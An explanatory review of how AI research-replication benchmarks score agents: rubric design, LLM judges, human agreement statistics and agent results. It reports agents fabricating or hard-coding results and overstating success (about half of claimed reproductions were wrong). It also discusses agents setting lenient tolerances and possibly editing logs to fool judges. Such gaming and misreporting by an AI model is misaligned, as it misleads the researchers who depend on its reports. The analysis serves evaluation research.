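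Salunkhe and colleagues chose a veto for RECLAIM. Their judge, which they call an auditor, gives each attempt a whole number from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction, and 6 or more as at least a partial one. The auditor also records every violation it finds and how severe it is. If it marks any violation as highly severe, a fixed program sets the score to zero, regardless of how the auditor scored the rest of the attempt. Severe violations include copying results, hard-coding them, and reporting a substitute measurement as if it were the target. The auditor still has to decide whether a violation happened and how serious it was, but it can't give an attempt any credit once it has marked a violation as highly severe.

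An average lets an agent make up for fabrication with a good plot. A veto prevents this but makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. If the judge wrongly accuses the honest agent in the table, the average falls from 0.60 to 0.40, while a veto would reduce it to zero. Violations also range from lapses, such as forgetting to mention a shortened training run, to fraud, such as inventing data, which is presumably why RECLAIM assigns them severities.

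Giving every criterion a veto would be unworkable with long rubrics. PaperBench's rubrics have 416 leaves on average. If a judge were right about 99% of leaves and its mistakes were independent, a flawless attempt would pass every leaf only about 1.5% of the time ($0.99^{416} \approx 0.015$). Scattered mistakes affect a weighted average much less, so it seems best to average ordinary criteria and keep the veto for the few violations that make the rest of the work worthless.

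### Criteria that depend on one another

Averaging can also give a misleading score when nobody cheats. In the rubric for the imagined paper on scrambled labels, 5 of the 10 points were for a winning margin close to the reported one, and 2 were for scrambling the labels. Suppose the agent implements both methods, forgets to scramble the labels, and happens to get a 15-point margin on clean data. It fails only the scrambling criterion and scores 80%. But the 5 points for the margin are unearned, because a margin on clean data is no evidence for a claim about wrong labels.

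PaperBench's rubrics express dependencies between requirements only loosely, through their order. Later requirements under a parent depend on earlier ones, so matching a result comes after implementing the method behind it. The order doesn't show which earlier requirements are necessary, and the scoring formula doesn't use it, though the judge's context includes some of the preceding criteria. Starace and colleagues suggest adding an explicit dependency graph in future.

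With such a graph, the simplest rule would give a criterion credit only if its prerequisites also had credit:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i \prod_{j \in P(i)} \tilde{s}_j,$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's original mark and $P(i)$ is the set of prerequisites for criterion $i$. If the margin depends on the three criteria before it, the attempt on clean data drops from 80% to 30%.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), which deals with rubric rewards in general, describes a way to generate the graph of prerequisites by first giving each criterion a role. Core criteria can be prerequisites for other core criteria and for bonus and penalty criteria, but bonus and penalty criteria can't be prerequisites for core ones. Applicability criteria determine whether a bonus or penalty criterion matters in a given case. For example, a disclaimer about medical uncertainty matters more in a response that gives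 clinical advice. Similarly, Replica penalizes shrinking an experiment only if the full version would have fitted into the hour.

Dependence is easy to confuse with redundancy, which needs a different remedy. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests imagining the rubric without one of the criteria. If only the allocation of points would change, the criterion is redundant. "Code compiles" and "passes tests" are not redundant, because code can compile and still fail its tests. PaperBench's code, execution and results leaves for a single experiment are also dependent but not redundant. Deleting some of them would lose information because they measure different things, while a dependency graph would keep them all.

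Prerequisites have a similar drawback to vetoes. If the judge wrongly fails an early criterion, everything that depends on it fails too. This would be a problem in PaperBench, where the judge is least accurate on the code leaves that would be prerequisites for most of the others. *PAPERBENCHX* uses a narrower rule, under which the agent loses credit only for the leaves that depend on a missing output file, and other evidence from the same run still counts.

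### Who writes the rubric

For each PaperBench paper, two research engineers drafted the rubric and revised it through several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. Each rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality.

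Involving a paper's authors makes its rubric less likely to contain plain mistakes about the paper, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions would be just as valid. Two careful writers could disagree about whether a secondary experiment deserves a weight of 1 or 3, and the choice would change every agent's score. Comparisons between agents on the same rubrics are therefore safer than claims about what a score means by itself.

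Salunkhe and colleagues avoided most of this work. They wrote one general rubric for all 100 papers and froze it before grading began, so they couldn't adjust the standard after seeing how a model had done. Only the target result and its margin are specific to each paper.

Replica needed rubrics for 310 tasks, and its builders hope for far more. Even at ten hours per rubric, 36,000 tasks would take 360,000 hours, or about 180 experts working full time for a year. Falck and colleagues therefore have Claude Opus 4.7 write the rubrics. A short prompt sets out the five dimensions, and the model fills in what each one means for the task. They don't show it the original figure, because they feared it would write criteria about axis ranges and exact values and neglect the paper's claims. The model therefore has to describe a good visual match for a figure it hasn't seen. The judge does see the figure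 and can partly compensate for this.

In early attempts to automate PaperBench's longer rubrics, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 summarised papers very well but struggled to write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after extensive work on the prompts. The drafts were also hard to check and correct because the rubrics were so complex. Today's models are far more capable, and Replica requires much less of them.

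In the most relevant recent study, *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested model-written rubrics for paper reproduction. They converted rubrics into checklists and had two models write their own under four different procedures. They then measured how similar the models' criteria were in meaning to those in the reference rubrics, and whether judges gave similar scores with either rubric. Augmented versions of the procedure brought the scores much closer together, and the best came near the human baseline. The similarity in meaning improved more modestly.

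So a model can write a rubric that gives roughly the right scores without listing exactly the same criteria as an expert. That is good news for benchmarks but less reassuring for training, where the agent's behaviour gradually changes to suit the rubric. Two rubrics that give similar scores to ordinary attempts may give different scores to attempts by an agent that has trained on one of them for hundreds of steps.

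Hong and colleagues also found that the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, adapted less well to different kinds of paper, and were biased towards high scores. The excessive detail and the bias towards high scores may be connected. If the ten code leaves in the attempt that scored 57.5% were split into 20, of which 18 passed, and all criteria counted equally, the same work would pass 19 of 23 criteria, or 83%. Code has many details to ask about, while a paper may have only one main result, so a writer who keeps adding criteria tends to add them for code.

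A bias towards high scores matters most when people read the score as a measure of ability. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so adding the same amount to every attempt's score doesn't change the training signal. But extra criteria that every attempt passes are a problem, because they reduce the share of the score that comes from criteria that separate good attempts from bad ones. Noise in the judge's marks can then hide the differences between attempts.

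Generated rubrics can also be far too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), an experiment on grading reports, a checklist of six handwritten questions passed 95.8% of correct reports, while a checklist of 12 generated questions passed 4.2%. Both checklists rejected every flawed report. The generated questions mostly failed correct reports for leaving out things nobody had asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A report had to satisfy every question to pass. On another set of reports, allowing a single "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the judge's answers unchanged. Asking about too much can therefore make a rubric lenient when its criteria are averaged and harsh when all of them must pass.

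Research outside paper replication also favours human writers. *RubricBench* (Zhou et al., 2026) found a substantial gap between rubrics written by people and those written by leading models. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), models working without examples tend to write sensible but generic criteria. Showing them rubrics for similar questions helped, though it also produced more overlapping criteria. Providing examples would be easy to try in paper replication, where experts have already written 20 detailed rubrics for PaperBench.

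Which model writes the rubric and which one applies it may also matter. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that models applied their own criteria consistently but differed from one another. In Replica, Anthropic's Claude writes the rubrics and OpenAI's Codex applies them, so Codex may interpret a criterion differently from Claude. Using two models also has an advantage, because a single model might overlook the same flaw both when writing the rubric and when grading.

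A bad rubric can be worse than none, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). One safeguard is to try each rubric on work already known to be good, as the experiment with correct reports did, but such work is scarce for machine-learning papers. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or buggy.

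## Grading an attempt and testing the judge

Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one PaperBench attempt by hand. Even at 12 hours and $100 an hour, the figures they use for comparison, grading one attempt would cost $1,200. PaperBench, Replica and RECLAIM all use a language model as the judge instead, and their builders have compared each judge with people. The results are fairly encouraging for PaperBench and RECLAIM but much weaker for Replica, the only one of the three that its builders used for training.

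### One leaf through SimpleJudge

PaperBench's judge is a program called SimpleJudge, which sends prompts to a language model, normally OpenAI's o3-mini. It grades every leaf separately. For example, the encoder leaf in the rubric for functional reward encodings covers a step that is meant to sort rewards into 32 bins by rescaling them, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. Suppose an agent has submitted 60 files and put this step in one called helpers.py.

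1. SimpleJudge filters the files. For a code leaf it keeps source code, documentation and settings files, and drops folders of installed packages.
2. If everything left fits into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), with 10,000 tokens to spare, SimpleJudge includes all of it. Otherwise it shows the model a list of the file names, asks for a ranking by relevance to the leaf, and includes only the top ten, or fewer if ten won't fit.
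3. The model receives the paper, the addendum, some preceding criteria, the leaf and the chosen files. For some papers there is also a second addendum for the judge alone, with reference information that the agent never saw.
4. The model describes what a correct solution would look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a 1 or a 0 with its reasons.
5. GPT-4o extracts the score from this answer.

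The ranking in step 2 depends on file names, and the name helpers.py doesn't indicate what the file contains. If the file misses the top ten, the model doesn't receive the relevant code. Under the grading prompt, the model must still assume it has all the files and treat anything missing as a failure, so correct code can fail because of its file name. Result leaves have a similar problem, because for them SimpleJudge includes only text files that might hold tables of numbers and that changed during the clean run. If an agent saved its results only as an image and didn't print the numbers to the log, the model would have no results to grade.

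Even this small leaf needs interpretation. The bins start at 0, so a reward at the very top of the range becomes 32, which is a 33rd value. A careful programmer would move it down to 31. The judge then has to decide whether code that departs from the leaf's wording still meets the requirement. It should pass, but the judge also has instructions to be strict.

Grading one submission costs $66, which covers about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens, or roughly 125,000 tokens and 16 cents for each leaf in an average rubric. Most of the cost comes from rereading the same paper and code for every leaf. Starace and colleagues tried merging everything below the third level of the tree, so that the judge gave each large branch a single score between 0 and 1. This made grading ten times cheaper and barely changed the total score on one test submission. In other cases it worked badly,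 probably because the judge had to weigh many requirements at once.

### Judges that can run commands

SimpleJudge can only read, but Replica's judge is a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5) that works in the same workspace as the agent it grades, with the same tools and processor. The judge has ten minutes to compare the agent's plot with the original figure and examine the code, its history, the write-up and the full record of the attempt.

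Rerunning the agent's code is most useful when a plot looks right but might not be. The judge could check that the plotted values match the training log, or repeat a short run with a different random starting point. Ten minutes isn't enough to repeat an hour-long experiment, so the judge has to choose what to check and may choose badly.

Replica's rubrics include examples to guide scoring. One task comes from a paper on boosting, a technique that adds up many tiny decision trees. The hidden figure has ten panels, one for each input variable, and the curves should be U-shaped and nearly identical. On support for the claim, ten clear U-shapes earn 1, and a mix of good and noisy curves earns 0.5. Flat or wildly different curves earn 0 if the agent doesn't acknowledge the problem.

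An agent can earn a lot of credit by being candid about its results. A rubric for comparing two kinds of recurrent network allows full marks for the claim even when the results differ from the paper's, if the difference comes from scaling down and the agent still shows the comparison and clearly states the caveat. This rule is reasonable with a one-hour limit, but the judge has to work out whether the smaller scale explains the difference or whether the agent made a mistake and blamed the scale.

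RECLAIM's auditor, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5, can also execute commands, but only to check saved work. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct it to distrust the agent's report and trace each number to the command that produced it. It checks the method, data and scale of the experiment against the target. If the logs don't contain enough evidence to answer a question, it writes its own scoring script and runs it on the saved outputs. For the imagined paper on scrambled labels, it could calculate both networks' accuracies by comparing their saved predictions with the true labels.

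The auditor has at most 25 rounds per attempt, and each command it runs can take at most 60 seconds. It can add files to the agent's folder but can't overwrite any. A fixed program then checks the auditor's verdict for one kind of contradiction. If the auditor gives partial or full credit but also reports no evidence that the code ran, the program cuts the score to 1 out of 10.

The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successful reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, fewer than the 27 the auditor confirmed. A judge that relied on these reports would have ranked the two agents in the wrong order.

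RECLAIM's auditor can catch a wrongly calculated accuracy, but it relies on logs to establish where the predictions came from, and the agent could have edited those logs. PaperBench's clean run establishes where the outputs came from, but SimpleJudge can't calculate anything from them. Combining RECLAIM's auditor with a clean run would be an obvious improvement, though it would take more compute.

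### Precision, recall and F1

To test a judge that gives pass or fail verdicts, researchers have people grade the same work and count the disagreements. They usually summarise the counts with three numbers. *Precision* is the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed. *Recall* is the share of the human graders' passes that the judge found. *F1* combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

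where $TP$ is the number of correct passes, $FP$ the number of false passes and $FN$ the number of criteria that the judge wrongly failed. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both fairly high.

Here are three invented judges grading the same 200 leaves, of which an expert has passed 60:

| | Balanced judge | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passes | 50 | 57 | 43 |
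| False passes | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong fails | 10 | 3 | 17 |
| Correct fails | 130 | 120 | 140 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| **F1** | **0.83** | **0.83** | **0.83** |

All three judges have the same F1, but they would give different scores. If the leaves had equal weight, the true score would be 30%. The balanced judge would give 30%, the lenient one 39% and the strict one 22%. The number of false passes is especially important for training, and it can't be determined from F1 alone.

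### How closely SimpleJudge matches human graders

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval to test judges. They hand-graded every leaf for partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set. Some replications were written from scratch, and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. The researchers then ran SimpleJudge with different models and averaged the results over the five papers.

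| Model in SimpleJudge | Cost per paper | F1, all leaves | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | $0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its judge because o1 cost over 12 times as much and was hardly better. Random guessing scores 0.49, so o3-mini's score of 0.83 is about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. On code leaves, o3-mini gets only halfway.

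The judge is least accurate on code leaves, which makes sense. To grade a result, it often only has to compare a number in a file with a number in the paper, and many attempts have no such number. To grade code, it has to work out what a program does without running it. Unfortunately, code leaves probably carry most of the weight. Starace and colleagues consider 0.72 acceptable for tracking progress on them. That seems fair for comparing agents whose scores are far apart, but less so when they differ by only a few points.

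JudgeEval's error rates may not carry over to ordinary attempts. o3-mini was wrong on 17% of the JudgeEval leaves, but it can't be wrongly passing close to 17% of execution leaves in general, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts scored only 1.8% on those leaves. Most of them are easy to mark as failed because the judge can see from the log that the step never ran. Mistakes are more likely on work that is nearly right, and attempts will contain more of that as agents improve, so the same judge could become less accurate on PaperBench over time.

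None of the JudgeEval submissions came from an agent trained to score well with the judge. Starace and colleagues recommend testing judges on adversarial submissions, which are designed to fool them. They also acknowledge that their judge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same work.

All the models in the table are old. Newer ones are better at checking whether an agent's work meets a criterion, so a judge built today would probably score higher than an F1 of 0.83. But even the strongest models still make a substantial number of mistakes when the work is long and complicated.

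### How closely RECLAIM's auditor matches human graders

Salunkhe and colleagues tested their auditor on all 396 attempts that started, out of 400 planned. Three human graders divided the attempts between them, so one person graded each. They had the same files and rubric as the auditor but didn't know its scores. The auditor's F1 was 0.82 for judging whether an attempt had reproduced the result.

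F1 is a better measure than accuracy here because successes were rare. The auditor confirmed only 73 reproductions, so a judge that rejected every attempt would have agreed with the auditor on 82% of them but had an F1 of zero.

An F1 of 0.82 means that human graders would have rejected between none and roughly 30% of the auditor's 73 confirmed reproductions. If the graders accepted about 105 attempts, including all of the auditor's 73, there were no false passes. If they accepted 73 attempts in total, about 60 were accepted by both, leaving 13 false passes and 13 wrong fails. If they accepted only 51, all of which the auditor accepted too, there were 22 false passes. Precision and recall would narrow this range, and they matter for anyone who wants to use RECLAIM's auditor as a reward.

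Many of the disagreements may be over borderline cases. Of the 73 confirmed reproductions, 52 scored exactly 8 out of 10, the lowest passing mark, given for a success with minor caveats. An attempt can get a 7 if its number is close enough but its method differs from the paper's in some unresolved way. Two careful people could easily give the same attempt a 7 and an 8, and F1 would count this as a complete disagreement.

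Salunkhe and colleagues compare their 0.82 with PaperBench's 0.83, but the two numbers measure performance on different tasks. SimpleJudge checks one small requirement at a time, such as how the encoder rounds a reward, while the auditor judges a whole attempt after weighing the evidence, the method and the size of any deviation. Scoring 0.82 on the broader task is arguably more impressive. But the auditor's human graders worked from the same logs as the auditor, so an agent that edited its logs convincingly would have fooled both, and their matching verdicts would have counted as agreement.

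### How closely Replica's judge matches expert rankings

Because Replica's scores are continuous, Falck and colleagues compared rankings instead of verdicts. They recruited people who had or were working towards doctorates at leading research universities and paid them £150 per task. In the study of the judge, 19 of these experts produced 76 rankings. Each ranking covered six attempts at one figure: four from different stages of Faraday's training, one by Claude and one by Codex. The experts did not know which was which, but they could look at the original figure, the code and the record of each attempt. Falck and colleagues told them to judge the science rather than the formatting, and to trust their own judgement.

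Falck and colleagues also built a simpler judge for comparison. It used the same model, but with one fixed prompt based on the experts' instructions instead of a separate rubric for each task.

They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0. Six attempts make 15 pairs. The last column below converts each tau into the share of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties.

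| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge and experts | 0.15 | 58% |
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 | 60% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the plain judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |

Random ordering would put half of the pairs in the same order, so 60% is not much better than chance. The rubric judge's advantage over the plain judge is 0.04, which is very small for a study of ten tasks.

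Falck and colleagues also looked at the pairs that the two judges ranked in opposite orders, excluding those where either judge's scores differed by 0.02 or less. The experts agreed with the rubric judge on 63% of these. The p-value was 0.109, which means if experts had no preference between the judges, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 11% of the time. By the usual standard of 5%, this isn't enough to conclude that the rubric helped.

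The choice of tasks makes all of these numbers harder to interpret. Falck and colleagues started with 131 tasks that they thought an expert could assess, and picked ten on which the two judges disagreed most. This is an efficient way to find out which judge is better, since tasks where the judges agree can't separate them, but it lowers both judges' measured agreement with the experts. When the judges put a pair in opposite orders, exactly one of them agrees with any given expert, so their average agreement on such pairs is 50% however good they are elsewhere. On a random sample of tasks, the rubric judge would probably have matched the experts better than 0.19 suggests.

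Falck and colleagues' claim that their judge "reliably captures human taste" is stronger than this study supports. The study doesn't establish how well the judge does on ordinary tasks, and the judge did poorly on contested ones. Their separate study of experts' preference for Faraday is more favourable, but it covers only attempts that the judge had rated far apart.

### Consistency, accuracy and human disagreement

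Repeated runs of the rubric judge agreed with each other far more than with the experts. Consistency is useful because random variation in a judge's output makes it a poor reward, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. If it always ranked attempts by how tidy their plots were, two runs would agree perfectly, but the ranking would be a poor measure of replication.

Running a judge several times helps only with mistakes that vary from run to run. If a judge is wrong about a leaf 17% of the time and its mistakes are independent across runs, the majority verdict of three runs will be wrong about 8% of the time, and that of five runs about 4%. In practice the mistakes are not independent. If a judge makes a mistake because the paper describes a method badly, it will probably make the same mistake on every run, and the majority verdict will be wrong too.

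Grading the same work with different models can expose errors that rerunning one model would miss. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole papers, in which the share of its papers judged comparable to human originals ranged from 13.64% to 81.82% depending on the judging model. Each model might have given consistent scores across runs, but they can't all have been right. Differences this large are less likely in replication, which is easier to judge than original work, but a score from a single judging model still deserves some suspicion.

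Human disagreement makes a judge's accuracy harder to measure. In Replica's study, two experts put only 65% of pairs in the same order, so an expert's ranking is itself a rough measure of quality. A good judge could still agree with an expert on more than 65% of pairs. Suppose there is a correct order, and each expert independently gets 77% of pairs right. Two experts would then agree on about 65%, because they would both be right on $0.77^2 \approx 59\%$ and both wrong on $0.23^2 \approx 5\%$. A perfect judge would agree with each expert on 77%. The rubric judge agreed with experts on 60%, which would mean that it got about 67% of pairs right, somewhat worse than an expert, on tasks chosen to be contentious.

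That calculation assumes that the experts disagree only because they make mistakes, but they may also want different things. One expert may prefer a faithful experiment that came out badly, while another prefers a simplified one that clearly shows the effect. Adding experts would average out the mistakes but wouldn't settle which preference is right. A judge trained to match their average would learn a compromise that perhaps none of them holds.

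PaperBench and RECLAIM have the same problem in a milder form. PaperBench treats its human labels as correct and plots expert performance as ideal, while RECLAIM had one human grader per attempt. If the labels contain errors, a flawless judge would score below 1 for disagreeing with them, and a judge that made the same errors as the graders would score too high. Having two people grade the same attempts independently would show how much of the gap between 0.83 and 1 comes from the judge's errors.

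Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by planting faults. They could take a sound replication, change one thing, such as leaving the labels unscrambled or training the standard method for half as long, and check whether the judge detects the change. They would know the right answer because they had introduced the fault, and they could make it as subtle as they liked. Some of JudgeEval's submissions began as the original authors' code, so its builders already have suitable material.

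## What agents score and whether a high score means the result was replicated

In PaperBench's best-known result, from April 2025, an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% in the same experiment, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored 6% or less. Starace and colleagues gave each agent up to 12 hours per paper and averaged the scores from three attempts at each of the 20 papers.

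The scores depended heavily on the *scaffold*, the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. The main scaffold let an agent stop at any time, and every model except Claude often stopped early, saying it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that removed the option to stop and told the model to take only the next step. o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%, which reversed their order.

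For a human baseline, the team recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and could use assistants such as ChatGPT. On the three papers where the best attempt reached 48 hours, the experts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score hardly rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison somewhat favors the people because it uses their best attempts but o1's average.

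All of these models are obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Researchers have tested newer models in newer environments. Falck and colleagues, for example, ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on Replica. But Replica uses different papers and a different scoring rule, so its scores can't be compared with the experts' 41.4%. Even a PaperBench score above 41.4% would be weaker evidence of replication than it seems, because of where the points come from.

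### Credit for code that never produces the result

Starace and colleagues broke the scores down by type of leaf:

| Attempt | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to 12 hours | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, kept working for 12 hours | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, kept working for 36 hours | 26.0% | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best of three experts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

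o1, the agent with the highest 12-hour score, earned no points for matching the papers' results. These averages imply that at least 22 of its 24.4 points came from code leaves, which the judge grades without seeing any output. Even the experts earned between 29 and 37 of their 41.4 points from code.

The same arithmetic suggests that an agent with flawless code and no results would score roughly 40% to 51% on the experts' three papers, so it could beat the human baseline of 41.4% without replicating anything. When a developer announces that a model has passed that baseline, it is more informative to compare the model's score on results with the experts' 8.9%.

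Comparing scores on PaperBench and PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper version that grades only code, also tests whether code credit tracks replication. o1 averaged 43.4% on Code-Dev, and its scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48. The code-only score therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the full score (0.48² ≈ 0.23). Some of the rest is noise, because an agent's score on the same paper can change a lot between attempts.

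The fitted line is

$$\text{full score} = 0.45 \times \text{code-only score} + 5 \text{ points},$$

so an extra 20 points for code go with an extra nine points overall. This is close to what the weights alone would produce. Code carries about half the weight in the full score, and o1 earned almost nothing on the other half. The correlation is therefore mostly between code credit and a total made up of code credit. It contains very little information about whether better code led to more replicated results, because o1 replicated almost none.

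More time helped a little with the later stages. When o1 had 36 hours instead of 12, its code score stayed about the same, but its execution score rose from 4.5% to 7.4% and its results score rose from 0.0% to 1.4%. The overall score rose by only 1.6 points, so it doesn't show most of this change.

### How often agents get the whole result

RECLAIM reports a reproduction rate alongside its average score. The rate counts an attempt only if the agent ran the experiment itself and got the target result. By that standard, Salunkhe and colleagues confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts, or 18%. They tested four models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2.

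DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall. It reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%) in the Run tier, where the authors had released code, data and trained weights. In the Retrain tier, where it had to train the model itself, it reproduced 9 of 33 (27%). In the Reimplement tier, where it had to write the code, it reproduced 4 of 33 (12%). Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest rate in the Reimplement tier, with 5 of 33 (15%).

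DeepSeek's drop from 41% to 12% is too large to be due to chance, but its drop from 41% to 27% could be. The other three agents did about as well in the Retrain tier as in the Run tier, so missing code seems to matter more than missing weights. Papers without code may also be harder to replicate for other reasons, such as less careful descriptions of their methods.

The 41% is surprisingly low, given that agents have nearly perfect scores on CORE-Bench, which also supplies the authors' code. The choice of papers probably explains much of the difference. CORE-Bench kept only papers whose code its builders had already run, while Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the materials were available and left the agents to get them working on an unfamiliar cluster. RECLAIM's agents were also weaker. None ran on Claude, GPT or Gemini, so RECLAIM's rates shouldn't be taken as the limit of what agents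 could do in 2026.

Many more attempts earned at least a partial result, a score of 6 or more out of 10, than a full reproduction. In the Retrain tier, DeepSeek earned at least a partial result on 67% of papers and a full reproduction on 27%. MiniMax earned at least a partial result on 27%. Stronger agents earned at least a partial result much more often than weaker ones, but the rate of full reproduction varied much less across agents, from 15% to 27%.

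An agent whose scores rise from 3 out of 10 to 6 on most papers has improved a great deal, and its average score will rise too, but the number of papers it reproduces may hardly change.

### Why the attempts failed

A language model read the transcripts and assigned each attempt a main outcome, though 28 attempts received no label:

| Outcome | Attempts out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Faithful experiment, but the number fell outside the tolerance | 76 |
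| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model, dataset or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Couldn't build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |

(The auditor confirmed one more reproduction than the 72 in the table, for reasons that come up below.)

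The most common mistake was trusting a rebuilt method without checking any part of it. For the imagined paper on scrambled labels, a careful agent would train the standard method and confirm it reaches about 65% accuracy before spending hours on the new one. If the standard method reached only 40%, the agent would know something was wrong with its data or training code. An agent that skips this step and gets 52% with the new method can't tell whether the method or its own code is at fault. In successful attempts, agents that had to rebuild something usually checked it against a number in the paper before using much compute.

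Successful agents were also more likely to run the authors' main script. Agents ran it in 58 of the 73 confirmed reproductions (79%), compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). Part of that gap arises because the hardest papers, those in the Reimplement tier, have no script to run. The gap was smaller for quick small-scale trials, which agents ran in 62% of successes and 49% of failures.

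The two stronger agents made some mistakes less often, including rebuilding a method without checking it, but they measured the wrong released item about as often as the weaker agents. For example, a project might release three trained models with similar names, only one of which produced the number in the paper. This mistake may be hard for an agent to notice, because the code runs normally and produces a plausible number.

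Lack of compute explains few of the failures. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their compute grant on average. On the papers with the largest grant, 96 hours of H100 time, agents used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues suggest that these papers are also more complicated, since more of them need a full training run.

Agents in other environments stop early too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs from their behaviour and 97.4% of attempts ended before using half of the available tokens. In the PaperBench experiments, making agents work longer had mixed results. Removing the option to stop nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, and tripling o1's time raised its score very little. Working longer seems to help mainly when an agent has given up on work it could do.

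Agents were also poor judges of their own success. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 73, including at least eight that DeepSeek had achieved without claiming to. So at most 65 of the 128 claims were right by the auditor's standard, and at least 63, or about half, were wrong. The auditor makes mistakes too, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

### A faithful experiment that misses the number

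In RECLAIM, attempts that ran a faithful experiment but got a result outside the tolerance were slightly more common than successful ones. Counting every faithful experiment as a success would have raised the overall success rate from 18% to about 37%. Neither figure is clearly right, because some misses may be due to chance or to authors reporting their luckiest run.

Misses of this kind were most common in the Retrain tier, at 37 of 132 attempts, compared with 24 of 136 in the Run tier. We would expect this difference from random variation, because retraining a network from a different starting point changes the result, while evaluating the authors' already trained network usually doesn't.

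The score therefore depends heavily on who sets the tolerance. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) let the agent set it. In their workflow, an agent reads a paper, lists the claims to replicate, and writes a rule for accepting each one before it judges the output. It then runs the experiments without the authors' code. Separate software checks that each accepted claim has a logged run and a recorded comparison, and that the agent hasn't copied a figure from the paper.

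OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, attempted four papers three times each. Two of the papers are about physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy physical equations. The third is about discovering a system's equations from data, and the fourth is about inferring physical fields from measurements. Each attempt took between 1.2 and 13 hours. All 12 attempts ended with every claim marked as matched, 158 in total.

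Hans and Bilionis then chose 13 quantities from the papers, fixed a threshold for each, and applied the same thresholds to all three attempts. Of the 39 checks, 37 passed. The two results that failed had passed under the agent's own rules. In one, the agent's solution to the Schrödinger equation had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%. In the other, a coefficient in the equations of fluid flow was off by 16.4% against a threshold of 10%.

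Even the fixed thresholds left some room for judgement. One of the papers reports coefficient errors below 5% on clean data, but Hans and Bilionis allowed 10%, based on the amount of noise in the paper's other tests. For one coefficient on clean data, the three attempts had errors of 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All three passed, although the first error was larger than any the paper reports for clean data.

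The agent also decided how many claims there were. For the paper on inferring physical fields, it listed eight claims in each of two attempts and 25 in the other, mostly because that time it counted the panels of a figure separately. The percentage of claims matched therefore means little, because the agent controls both the number of claims and the standard for matching them.

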